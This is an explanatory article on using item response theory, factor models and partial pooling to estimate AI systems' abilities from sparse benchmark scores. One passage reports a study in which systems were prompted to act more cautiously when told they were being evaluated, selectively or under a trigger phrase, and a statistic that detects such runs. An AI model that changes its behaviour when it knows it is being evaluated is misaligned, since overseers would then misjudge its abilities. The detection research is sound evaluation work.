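# Item response theory and partially pooled factor models for AI benchmark scores

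## How item response models turn scores into abilities and difficulties

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that psychologists and educational testers use to score examinations. Each model gives the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly as a function of the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Both are unknown, and the analyst estimates them together, on one scale, from the table of right and wrong answers. Researchers now apply the same models to AI systems, with benchmarks in place of examinations. Latent-factor models, which are closely related, are used to estimate unobserved quantities that make scores on several benchmarks rise and fall together. Either kind of model can include partial pooling, which means estimating related systems jointly so that the estimate for a system with few scores also draws on scores from its group.

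A "system" here means an AI model in a stated configuration (reasoning effort, tools and prompt). An "item" is whatever the analyst scores as a unit, such as one question or a whole benchmark.

### Why raw averages mislead

The table of systems and benchmarks is mostly empty. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 4,493 scores by crawling release posts, technical reports and leaderboards. The scores covered 188 systems and 316 benchmarks but filled only 7.6% of the cells. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped systems and benchmarks with few scores, the table had 84 systems and 133 benchmarks and was 23.3% full.

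Scores are also missing for systematic reasons. Most published scores are for popular systems on popular benchmarks, and much of the rest of the table is blank. Developers also choose which scores to publish, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as picking benchmarks that favor their own systems. Two Indian systems, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published score on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, although several systems of similar size do. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers skipped the test or withheld the result.

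So a system's average score depends partly on which benchmarks it has taken. Averaging would still have a weakness if every system had taken every benchmark. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, trace averaging to classical test theory, an older approach in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error. In practice, that approach treats every question as equally informative.

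### The Rasch model and a worked link

The simplest repair is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter logistic or 1PL. It gives the probability that system i succeeds on item j as

P = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability of success, P, depends only on the difference θ − b. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. The logit function, ln(p/(1 − p)), converts a score p back into a difference. Under the model, logit P = θ − b, which is why people call the unit a logit.

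That is enough to compare systems that have never taken the same test. Suppose system A scores 50% on test 1 and 27% on test 2, while system B scores 73% on test 2 and has no score on test 1. We treat each test as a single item.

- A's 50% has a logit of 0, so test 1 is exactly as difficult as A is able.
- A's 27% has a logit of about −1, so test 2 lies one logit above A.
- B's 73% has a logit of about +1, so B lies one logit above test 2 and therefore two logits above A.
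- Test 1 is level with A, hence two logits below B, and B should score about 88% on it.

The model can compare B with systems that took test 1 even though B did not, which psychometricians call linking. Linking is useful when, for example, a system C has only one score, 80% on test 1. Raw averages rank C (80%) above B (73%). But the logit of 80% is 1.39, which places C 1.39 above A and 0.6 below B, so C should score only about 60% on test 2.

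The comparison works because the item's difficulty cancels. On test 2, B's odds of success are 73 to 27 and A's are 27 to 73, a ratio of about 7.3. The ratio is the same on any other item, since e^(θ_B − b) divided by e^(θ_A − b) is e^(θ_B − θ_A) whatever b is. Georg Rasch called this property specific objectivity. In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) insist that analysts can claim it only where the Rasch model fits the data. They also prove that under this model the number of correct answers holds all the information about ability, so knowing which questions a system got right adds nothing. The Rasch ranking can therefore differ from the ranking by plain accuracy only when some systems haven't taken every item.

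The link between the two tests depends entirely on A, the only system that took both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that changing the evaluation harness (the software that poses the questions and marks the answers) can move a score by more than five points. If A had scored 32% on test 2 instead of 27%, the gap between A and B would shrink from 1.99 logits to 1.75, and the forecast for B on test 1 would fall from 88% to 85%. Without A's score on test 2, the comparison between A and B would be undefined, because the model could raise or lower B's ability and test 2's difficulty together by any amount without changing its predictions for the remaining scores.

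### Slopes, floors and ceilings

The Rasch model gives every item a curve of the same shape and moves it left or right. The two-parameter logistic (2PL) model lets the steepness differ too:

P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), with aⱼ > 0.

The discrimination a changes how steep the curve is but not its 50% point, which stays at b. The slope there is a/4 per unit of ability, so a gain of 0.1 in θ adds about 2.5 percentage points to the expected score when a = 1 and about 5 when a = 2. A steep item separates systems whose ability is close to its difficulty but barely distinguishes among those far above it, which nearly all pass, or among those far below it, which nearly all fail. Under the 2PL, the number of correct answers no longer contains all the information the answers give about ability, because a correct answer on a steep item is more informative than one on a flat item.

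Differences in slope matter a lot for linking. In the example of A and B, if test 2 has a slope of 2 while test 1 keeps a slope of 1, the two-logit gap between their scores on test 2 corresponds to one unit of ability, and B's expected score on test 1 drops from 88% to 73%. The three scores in the example are consistent with either set of slopes. Estimating the relative slopes requires several systems with scores on both tests, and a table that is 23% full does not always contain them.

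Multiple-choice questions need a floor, since a system that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by luck. The three-parameter logistic (3PL) model adds one:

P = cⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)).

The guessing parameter c raises the bottom of the curve and compresses the rest. With c = 0.25, a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty scores 62.5%, instead of the 50% it would score with c = 0. Far below the difficulty, the score barely changes with ability. For an item with a = 1, a system that improves from four logits below the difficulty to three goes from 26.3% to 28.6%.

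*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) shows that ignoring the floor can badly distort results. Paquin and Jain used MMLU, a test of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, to ask whether strong systems lose more accuracy than weak ones as questions require longer chains of reasoning. For each of 1,000 systems, they regressed success on a measure of reasoning depth, using the science and mathematics questions. The slopes correlated with ability at −0.77, which looks like a strong effect. But a weak system already scores near 25% and can't fall much lower, so its slope is flat whether or not the effect is real. When Paquin and Jain simulated answers from a 3PL model with a floor of 0.25 and no such effect, the same procedure gave a correlation of −0.90. When they included the floor in the model, the effect kept its sign but shrank to 0.086 logits per standard deviation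 of depth per unit of ability.

A four-parameter version (4PL) adds a ceiling below 100% on the probability of a correct answer. Its best use so far is finding broken questions. If the answer key is wrong, strong systems consistently "fail" the item, and a 2PL or 3PL can only fit this as high difficulty or odd discrimination. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a ceiling to each of 19,164 items, then checks whether a ceiling of zero explains the responses better than a ceiling of one. It needs this check because the fitted ceiling alone can miss an error. One mislabelled item had a fitted ceiling of 0.73, which looks almost normal. The full model has about 80,000 parameters and several local optima, so the audit first estimates abilities from well-behaved items, then holds them fixed while fitting all 19,164 items one by one.

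Most of this mathematics comes from psychology. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone showed how to use pairwise comparisons to place attitudes on a numerical scale. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two AI answers, bases its ratings on the same idea. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, pioneered the theory of latent ability in the 1950s. Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published his model in 1960. According to Truong and Koyejo, the formula had appeared before, and his own contribution was to require that comparisons between people not depend on the items. Allan Birnbaum set out the 2PL in a chapter of Lord and Melvin Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* in 1968. Testing organizations widely adopted these methods once personal computers could fit the models. Machine-learning researchers began using IRT in the mid-2010s, at first to study individual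 datasets and classifiers. In 2021, Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues argued for leaderboards that weight questions by how informative they are. From 2024, projects such as tinyBenchmarks and metabench used IRT to cut large benchmarks to between 1% and 3% of their questions.

### Where zero lies, and how long a unit is

The example of A and B leaves the zero point of the scale undefined. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes neither the differences θ − b nor the predicted scores. Because all such versions fit the data equally well, the analyst has to choose one. Options include making the difficulties sum to zero, setting the average ability to zero, or fixing the value of one benchmark or system as an anchor.

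The unit of the scale is also arbitrary. It seems natural in the Rasch model only because the model sets every slope to 1. In the 2PL, multiplying all abilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all discriminations by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged. Paquin and Jain fix both the zero point and the unit with a prior that gives the abilities mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their strongest system has an ability of 3.14, roughly three standard deviations above the average of those 1,000 open-weight systems. The same system would get a different number in a stronger cohort. Differences between abilities are meaningful within one fit, but a θ of 2 from another fit can't be interpreted on the same scale until shared items or systems link the two fits. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, the makers of a published scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can choose any range they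 find readable.

### What the models take for granted

The estimates depend on the assumption that a single ability number for each system applies to every item. If test 1 is about coding and test 2 is about law, B's lead on test 2 is weak evidence about its performance on test 1, and the 88% has no basis. Models with several abilities per system relax this assumption but have more parameters to estimate.

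A less visible assumption is local independence, which means that once ability is known, success on one item carries no further information about success on another. This lets the analyst multiply the item probabilities together when fitting the model. MMLU's questions came in subject blocks, and questions within a block share topic, source and format. Paquin and Jain therefore put the effective number of independent observations closer to 57 than to 14,042. When they allowed for the clustering in a regression of difficulty on features of the text, their standard errors grew by a median factor of 1.65. Jo and Wilson remark that generative systems, unlike people, do make independent errors across questions. That seems right in the sense that a system normally answers each question without fatigue or memory of the last one, but it does not remove the clustering by subject. For example, a system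 trained heavily on medical text will do better than its θ predicts on the medical questions as a group.

Finally, an item must work the same way for every system. If it is easier for one group of systems than for another group of equal ability, it has what psychometricians call differential item functioning. Paquin and Jain found some on MMLU when they compared families of architectures.

Translation can unintentionally change how an item behaves. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 systems the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and fitted the models separately in each language. Under the 3PL, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.47 for the items' difficulty, 0.35 for guessing and 0.10 for discrimination. Related languages agreed much better than distant ones. In the 1PL fits, difficulties correlated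 at 0.72 between German and Russian and at 0.19 between French and Telugu. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, Dhar and colleagues traced the instability to particular items that shifted in translation, so a problem and its translation may be different items for measurement purposes.

Rewording a question can also change a system's score. Jo and Wilson compared the scores of seven small open-weight systems on the original questions from eight tasks with their average scores over natural rephrasings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of system and task, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by as much as 15 percentage points, and the direction of the difference was not consistent across systems. They also prove that a benchmark with correlated phrasings cannot separate ability from the effect of wording, because raising the ability by any constant and lowering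 the wording effect by the same constant leaves the expected responses unchanged. Adding more phrasings of each question helps separate the two, but adding more questions in the same style does not.

### The same equation as a factor model

Take the logit of both sides of the 2PL and multiply out:

logit P = aⱼθᵢ − aⱼbⱼ.

For each item this is a straight line in ability, with slope a and intercept −ab. A one-factor model of logit scores looks like this:

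yᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼFᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where y is the logit of the observed score, F the latent factor, λ the item's loading on it, μ an intercept and ε an error. Set F = θ, λ = a and μ = −ab, and apart from the error term the equations are one and the same. Difficulty is then −μ/λ, so a benchmark with loading 2 and intercept −2 has difficulty 1. Truong and Koyejo state the special case in which all loadings equal 1, and that is the Rasch model. Anyone who runs a one-factor analysis on logit scores has fitted a 2PL curve to them, whatever name goes on the result.

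The two models differ in where the noise comes from. An item response model generates right and wrong answers from P, so the number of questions determines how much a score can vary by chance. The factor model adds an error to the logit, and its simplest form gives this error the same size for every score on a benchmark. That assumption fails for scores near 0% or 100%. On 100 independent questions, the sampling error is about 0.2 logits for a score of 50% and about 0.7 for a score of 98%. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite logit, so the analyst has to trim them or leave them out.

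The logit form is still useful for prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of method and score transformation by hiding known scores and trying to recover them. Among the methods that could fill every cell, a two-factor model on logits did best, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. It predicts the kind of score that would appear in the public record, which mixes different harnesses and includes vendor-run tests, so a controlled re-run might give a different result.

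### Single questions or benchmark averages

The item in all these formulas can be a single question, which is what the theory's founders had in mind. Paquin and Jain's fit uses about 14 million question-level responses. When they split their systems into two random groups of 500 and estimated the difficulties separately in each, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, by contrast, would hold one number per system for all of MMLU.

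That one number leaves out how much difficulty varies within the benchmark, and this variation changes the shape of the curve relating ability to average score. If half the questions have difficulty −2 and half +2, and each follows the Rasch model exactly, a system at θ = 0 scores 50%. At θ = 1 it scores 61%, whereas a single item of difficulty 0 would give 73%. In logits of the average score, the step from θ = 0 to θ = 1 is worth 0.45, while the step from θ = 3 to θ = 4 is worth 0.90, twice as much, purely because of how the questions' difficulties are spaced. No single value of a describes such a benchmark, so a 2PL model fitted to averages gives a compromise value that depends on the abilities of the systems in the table.

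Averages also discard evidence needed to check the model, including signs of mislabelled questions, questions that favour one family of systems, and odd patterns of response. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) told systems in a prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every question and sometimes only on selected ones. They then tested a statistic for detecting systems that pass hard items while failing easy ones. This statistic cannot be calculated from a benchmark average. At a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary systems, it caught 90% of the runs in which the caution applied only to the system's weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It caught only 35% of the runs with uniform caution, since those look like an honest system of a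 different ability.

Averages are used because they are available for more systems. Developers seldom release question-level answers for their flagship systems, and the samples in question-level studies reflect this. Paquin and Jain's thousand systems all have open weights, and Dhar and colleagues included no systems above 20 billion parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected their own answers by querying 192 systems on 5,255 items through a commercial interface. For a table that includes the strongest systems on dozens of benchmarks, averages are usually the only data available.

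### How many parameters per item

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the extra parameters are worth having. Truong and Koyejo describe a Rasch school, which treats equal discrimination as a requirement of measurement and discards items that violate it, and a descriptive school, which changes the model to fit the items. When the items are a few dozen benchmarks, discarding those that don't fit could remove much of the score table, so in practice researchers tend to take the descriptive approach. They then have to decide how detailed a model the data can support.

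Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all four models, from 1PL to 4PL, to eight safety benchmarks, most of which score whether a system refuses harmful requests. A safe response counts as correct. They compared the models using likelihood-ratio tests and two criteria, AIC and BIC, that weigh fit against the number of parameters. The table gives each model's criterion value minus that of the 2PL, so a negative number means the model does better than the 2PL on that criterion.

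| Benchmark | Items | 1PL, AIC | 1PL, BIC | 3PL, AIC | 4PL, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | +1005 | −632 | +1132 | +2834 |
| HarmBench | 296 | +615 | −304 | −60 | +895 |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | +1088 | −280 | +450 | +1090 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | +903 | −1560 | +1066 | +3284 |
| AHB | 676 | +578 | −1539 | +603 | +2049 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | +787 | −3319 | +2880 | +5756 |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | +748 | +125 | +183 | +400 |
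| TruthfulQA | 817 | +460 | −2089 | +1554 | +2997 |

Adding a guessing floor, as the 3PL does, improves AIC only on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge passes some bad answers, which has the same effect as a floor. Adding a ceiling, as the 4PL does, never helps. On several benchmarks the 4PL fitted worse than the 3PL, which is impossible at a true optimum because the 4PL includes the 3PL as a special case, so the fitting routine failed to find the optimum.

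The choice between 1PL and 2PL is harder. The likelihood-ratio test rejects equal slopes on all eight benchmarks, and AIC agrees, but BIC favours the 1PL on seven. AIC and BIC disagree because BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily. AIC adds 2 for each parameter, while BIC adds the logarithm of the number of systems, which is about 5.1 with some 170 systems. The reported values for OR-Bench-Hard imply that separate slopes improved the fit by about 3,400 on the scale of these criteria, while the added penalty was about 2,600 under AIC and 6,700 under BIC.

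Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to BIC's penalty and keep the 2PL, noting that the fitted slopes differ roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Their explanation is fair, but they give too little weight to the result as a warning. The penalty is meant for cases like this one, with far more parameters than respondents, and their own evidence shows that some of the tenfold spread is noise. When they split the systems in half and picked the 25 most discriminating items from one half, those items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Shrinkage priors, which rein in extreme values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

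Tests on unseen data also mostly favour the 1PL. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares the models on four categories of prompts. The richer models fitted better in sample, but the 1PL predicted held-out responses best in three categories and the 3PL did so in the fourth. Dhar and colleagues also found that each added parameter mostly improved the fit within a language, but that subsets of questions chosen with the 1PL best preserved the ranking of systems. On their mathematics benchmark the margin was small. For systems left out of the fit, the rank correlation with the full test was 0.972 for the 1PL and 0.951 for the full 3PL. On translated MMLU they report 1.000 and 0.691. A perfect correlation from about 33 questions is doubtful, so the mathematics result is safer to rely on.

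Items almost certainly differ in slope, but with one or two hundred systems, estimating each slope freely fits a good deal of noise. A 2PL that shrinks the slopes towards a common value seems the sensible default. The problem is worse with benchmark averages. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table includes benchmarks with scores from at least eight systems, so a 2PL might have to estimate a benchmark's difficulty and slope from as few as eight numbers.

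## How partial pooling splits a score into system, family, task and time parts

Partial pooling can stabilize estimates of ability as well as slope. A new system may have scores on two benchmarks while an older one has scores on thirty. If a model treats both ability estimates as equally reliable, some new systems will rank near the top by chance. To pool abilities, the analyst has to specify which systems resemble each other, which requires a second equation in addition to the 2PL curve.

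### The full model

In this model an item is a whole benchmark, and y is the logit of the score of system i on benchmark j.

yᵢⱼ = aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) + εᵢⱼ, with εᵢⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

θᵢ = α_f + βtᵢ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, τ²)

α_f ~ N(μ, ω²)

N(0, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The first line is the one-factor model of logit scores, written with difficulties. The second line splits ability into an intercept α for the system's family f, a trend of β per year multiplied by the release date t, and a deviation u specific to the system. In the third line, the family intercepts also come from a common distribution, so the model pools families as well as systems.

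An invented example shows how the parts add up. A system's family starts with an ability of 0.4, and abilities rise by 0.8 a year. The system came out 1.5 years after the reference date and is 0.2 weaker than its family and release date would suggest. It takes a benchmark with difficulty 0.5 and slope 1.2.

| Part | Contribution to θ − b | Contribution to the logit score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | +0.4 | +0.48 |
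| Release date | +1.2 | +1.44 |
| The system's own deviation | −0.2 | −0.24 |
| Difficulty of the benchmark | −0.5 | −0.60 |
| Noise | none | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.9 | +1.38, a score of 80% |

An analyst sees only the 80% score, and no single score is enough to separate the system, family, task and time parts. Estimating each part requires a different comparison within the table of scores.

The noise variance σ² measures how far a system's scores fall from its own curve. It includes chance variation in which questions were asked, differences between harnesses, and real strengths in particular subjects that a single ability number can't capture. Only systems with several scores help estimate it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fits the first line of the model to 4,605 scores for 782 systems on 64 benchmarks to adjust the prices of AI services for quality. It estimates σ at 0.449 logits,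 and an upward deviation of that size moves a score of 50% to about 61%.

The variance τ² measures how much systems differ once family and date are known. The model estimates it from the spread of systems within families, after subtracting the variation due to measurement error. The family variance ω² is harder to estimate because a precise estimate requires many families. Data on twenty systems from one developer provide a lot of information about that developer but almost none about how much developers differ.

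The trend β is a slope, so it has no variance component of its own. The model estimates it from both successive releases within a family and comparisons between families. The trend also absorbs any drift in the tests, such as questions leaking into training data.

### Three ways to treat a group

Without pooling, the analyst estimates each system's ability from that system's scores alone. With complete pooling, the analyst gives every system in a group the same ability. With partial pooling, the analyst estimates how much ability varies within the group and uses that estimate to decide how much weight to give each system's own scores.

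Complete pooling makes little sense for abilities for most purposes, since the point is to tell systems apart, but it can be reasonable for other parameters. Zhu first gave each benchmark its own noise variance, and the fit broke down. The benchmark with the fewest scores had only five, and the curve can pass almost exactly through so few points. The estimated variance then falls towards zero and the likelihood grows without limit. Zhu settled on one σ for all 64 benchmarks, which is complete pooling. Partial pooling, which lets the variances differ but draws them from a common distribution, would probably have better described benchmarks that range from a few dozen puzzles to thousands of questions.

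Partial pooling has been used in machine learning before. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), Corani, Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers across many data sets with one joint model. They report a smaller estimation error than the usual practice of averaging each data set's results separately.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends partial pooling for evaluations that stop early. Its method stops repeating a question once a system's behaviour on it is consistent, and stops the whole evaluation once the overall estimate is precise enough. Some questions therefore get many more repeats than others, and pooling helps most when samples are uneven.

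Analysts can also use cross-validation, which scores a model on data held out of the fit, to choose whether to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices attempted five tasks, some with the help of a language model and others with only the internet. The researchers compared independent and partially pooled versions of the same regression this way and selected the partially pooled version with a term for each participant's skill.

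### Deriving the shrinkage weight

Suppose the scores of one system give an ability estimate θ̂ with standard error s. Its group has mean μ, and true abilities vary around that mean with variance τ². A compromise estimate is

θ̃ = μ + w(θ̂ − μ),

where w = 1 ignores the group and w = 0 ignores the system's own scores. Two things can make the compromise wrong. It keeps a fraction w of the measurement error, which contributes w²s² to the expected squared error. It also discards a fraction 1 − w of the system's real departure from the group, which contributes (1 − w)²τ² on average. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives ws² = (1 − w)τ², so the best weight is

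λ = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer when the distributions are normal. In classical test theory, the ratio is called reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects true differences. Partial pooling becomes no pooling as τ² goes to infinity and complete pooling as τ² goes to zero.

The number of benchmarks affects the weight through s. When the slopes and difficulties are known, s² is σ² divided by the sum of the squared slopes. With σ = 0.45, τ = 0.5 and slopes of 1, the weight is 0.55 for one score, 0.83 for four and 0.95 for sixteen.

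Zhu estimates abilities without pooling, then applies weights calculated using τ². To find τ², Zhu subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates around the group mean. The result is 0.275 when systems are grouped by the month they first appear in the price records, and 0.825 when all systems form one group.

| Standard error | Where it occurs | Weight, same month | Weight, all systems |
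|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | Smallest | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 0.084 | Median of the strongest fifth | 0.975 | 0.992 |
| 0.135 | Median of all 782 systems | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.187 | Median of the weakest fifth | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 3.337 | Largest | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A system with the median standard error keeps 94% of its distance from the month's average, so pooling barely changes its estimate. For the system at the bottom of the table, which has the largest standard error, the estimate is almost entirely the month's average. Its standard deviation after shrinkage, s√λ, is 0.518, close to the √0.275, or 0.524, of a system with no scores at all. A leaderboard that showed this estimate without comment would be ranking the system mostly by the month it appeared.

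Shrinkage can reverse a ranking. Suppose a sparsely tested system has an estimate of 1.5 with standard error 0.5, a well-tested system has an estimate of 1.3 with standard error 0.084, and the average for their month is 0.5. With τ² = 0.275, shrinkage toward that average lowers the sparsely tested system's estimate to 1.02 and the well-tested system's to 1.28.

The same formula applies to families. If ω² were 0.09 and every system had the median standard error, a family with two systems would keep 38% of its distance from the average family, and a family with twenty would keep 86%.

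### Why the strongest systems have the smallest standard errors

Zhu's estimates are generally more precise for stronger and newer systems. The median standard error falls from 0.187 in the weakest fifth of systems to 0.084 in the strongest, and from 0.197 for systems released in 2024 to 0.097 for those released in 2026. Zhu had expected the strongest systems to be the hardest to measure, because a saturated benchmark, on which every leading system scores near 100%, barely distinguishes them.

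This is mostly because developers and leaderboards test leading systems on more benchmarks than they do older or smaller systems. When Zhu added the number of scores per system to the analysis, it explained 69.0% of the variation in standard errors, up from 12.6%. Pooling therefore mainly changes the estimates for older and smaller systems, while the estimates for leading systems stay close to what their own scores imply.

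Because the model uses a single σ, a system's standard error depends on how many benchmarks it has taken and how steep they are, but not on its ability. The model therefore treats scores of 98% and 50% as equally precise in logits, even though the sampling error is much larger at 98%. Zhu notes that information does not vary with ability under this model and uses a separate measure to detect saturation. The coverage finding is solid, but the analysis could not have shown that ceilings make leading systems harder to measure, because the model's equations rule that out. The weight of 0.975 for the strongest fifth is probably too high for any system whose scores cluster near the top of its benchmarks.

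### Which group mean to use

Differences between months account for two-thirds of the variance in ability among Zhu's systems. The variance is 0.825 around one global mean, 0.376 around a straight line in time, and 0.275 around separate monthly means. Some of the drop from 0.376 to 0.275 is automatic, since separate means fit more closely than a line even if the true trend is a line. Date still clearly helps predict ability, so it makes little sense to shrink a system from 2026 towards an average that includes systems from 2023.

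Partial pooling shrinks an estimate more strongly towards the mean of a narrower group, because that group's τ² is smaller, but the mean is usually closer to the estimate. In an invented example, a system has an estimate of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5, the average for its month is 1.2, and the global mean is 0. Shrinking towards the global mean gives 1.53 and shrinking towards the month's average gives 1.62, so the choice makes little difference here.

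It matters a lot for a system that differs from its group. Suppose a developer releases a small, cheap system that same month, and its estimate is −0.5 with the same standard error.

| Group | Group mean | τ² | Weight | Ability after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 1 | −0.50 |
| All systems | 0 | 0.825 | 0.77 | −0.38 |
| Same month | 1.2 | 0.275 | 0.52 | +0.31 |
| Family of small systems | −0.6 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.56 |

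Zhu did not try a family version, so the family τ² is invented, like the means. The monthly mean raises the small system's estimate by 0.81 because most systems in its month are large. The family mean barely moves it, but only if the family is defined narrowly. If "family" meant everything the developer sells, with a mean of 1.0 and a τ² of 0.275, the estimate would be +0.21, nearly as far off as with the monthly mean. Whether families differ enough to justify a separate term has to be tested on data.

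Whether shrinkage helps a particular system depends on d, the system's true distance from the group mean. The expected squared error is s² without shrinkage and λ²s² + (1 − λ)²d² with it, so shrinkage helps when d² < 2τ² + s². With the monthly values and s = 0.5, the system has to be within 0.89 of the month's mean. If true abilities follow a normal distribution, about 91% of systems with that standard error fall within that range.

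Shrinkage makes the small system's estimate worse if its true ability really is −0.5. That is 1.7 below the mean, so shrinkage raises the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.72. If its true ability is near 1 and it scored low on two benchmarks by chance, shrinkage makes the estimate better. A few scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. This matters because the systems whose estimates get worse include those people most want to hear about, such as an unexpected leap by a little-known developer. A distribution for u with heavier tails than the normal would shrink such outliers less, but it would also correct fewer flukes.

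Zhu groups systems by the month in which they first appear in the price records, which can differ from the release date. Of the fifteen systems that entered in February 2025, eight were older ones newly added to the records. Zhu also includes the system being shrunk when computing the monthly mean, so a system that is alone in its month is its own group mean and doesn't move at all, however poorly measured it is. A joint fit of the full model would avoid this because it uses information from neighbouring months through the trend and gives imprecise systems less weight in the average.

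### When ability feeds a second analysis

The ability estimate is often an input to another calculation. For example, Zhu regresses the logarithm of a system's price on its ability and the month to find how fast prices fall at constant ability. The result depends heavily on the price gradient, the rise in log price per standard deviation of ability, because it converts the growing ability of the systems on sale into an equivalent price cut.

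Measurement error flattens such a gradient because it spreads the systems out along the ability axis without changing their prices. In the simplest case, where the standard errors are equal, it multiplies the slope by λ. Regression calibration replaces each estimate with its shrunken value θ̃ before the regression. This multiplies the spread of the estimates by λ too, so the slope is multiplied by 1/λ, which cancels the flattening.

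Plausible values take another route. They come from educational testing, where the aim is often to describe a population of pupils rather than to grade any one of them. Zhu draws 20 values of ability for each system from its posterior distribution (the range of abilities compatible with its scores, weighted by probability), runs the whole analysis once with each set and averages the 20 answers. The variance of the combined answer follows rules that the statistician Donald Rubin published for missing data:

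V = W + (1 + 1/L)B.

Here W is the average variance within one run, B is the variance between runs, and L is the number of draws. If the answer varies a lot between draws, B is large and the interval widens, so the final result includes the uncertainty about ability.

Zhu draws plausible values of ability from benchmark scores alone, so the random part of each draw is unrelated to price and flattens the gradient. At the median, the gradient under plausible values is 0.61 of the gradient at the point estimates. Drawing abilities from a joint model of scores and prices would remove this bias, but prices would then help determine the quality measure meant to explain them.

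| Treatment of ability | Median price gradient | Annual fall in log price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.43 to 1.07 |
| Point estimates | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.59 to 1.19 |

These rates correspond to annual price falls of 40%, 53% and 59%, all estimated from the same scores and prices. The rate also depends on the choice of group mean. Under regression calibration, it is 0.75 with monthly means, 0.79 with a linear trend and 0.63 with one global mean.

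The middle row is odd because calibration gives a flatter gradient than the raw point estimates. If the textbook assumptions held, it would undo the flattening and give a steeper one. One possible reason is that Zhu shrinks each system towards others that entered in the same month, while the regression compares all systems on sale in a month, old and new. Another is that errors in ability are related to price, for instance because cheap systems get less testing. Zhu says the data do not show which treatment is correct. The interval for regression calibration is also too narrow, since Zhu calibrates once, before resampling the prices, and the interval leaves out uncertainty about ability.

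The shrunken estimate is the natural best guess for one system, but shrunken estimates represent the whole population poorly because they bunch together. Their variance is λτ², which is only half the true variance when λ is 0.5, so a count of systems above some high threshold will be too low. Draws from a properly specified posterior keep the full spread.

### HiBayES, a working framework

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has released software for models of this kind. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it in *HiBayES* as a way to deal with small samples. They note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run, and claim robust estimates from fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

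HiBayES models counts of right answers. In one of its examples, a system's log-odds of success on a benchmark are the sum of an overall mean, a deviation for the system, a deviation for the system in a domain such as coding, and a deviation for the particular benchmark. Each deviation comes from a normal distribution with its own variance. Unlike in the full model above, the benchmark deviations are nested inside each system, so two systems that take the same benchmark don't share a difficulty parameter for it. The example also has no term for release date or family, although Luettgau and colleagues suggest using one system's results to predict another's from the same developer.

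Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from 2024, answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES put its score at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. An average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance instead lies midway between the two domain scores. This correction is sensible, but averaging the two scores would also achieve it.

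The second example compares the same Claude system with OpenAI's GPT-4o on four benchmarks. On DS-1000, a test of 1,000 data-science problems, the 95% intervals were 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. Conventional t-tests found the same difference.

Luettgau and colleagues observe that their intervals are wider than the standard errors of the raw averages, and they call this shrinkage. The comparison is unfair to the conventional method because a range of one standard error on either side of an estimate covers only about 68% of the probability, and any 95% interval is about twice as wide. For a score of 50% on 1,000 questions, the ordinary 95% interval is 47% to 53%, exactly what HiBayES gives. Pooling has no visible effect with this much data. When partial pooling does have an effect, it should normally make intervals narrower than no pooling would, by a factor of √λ.

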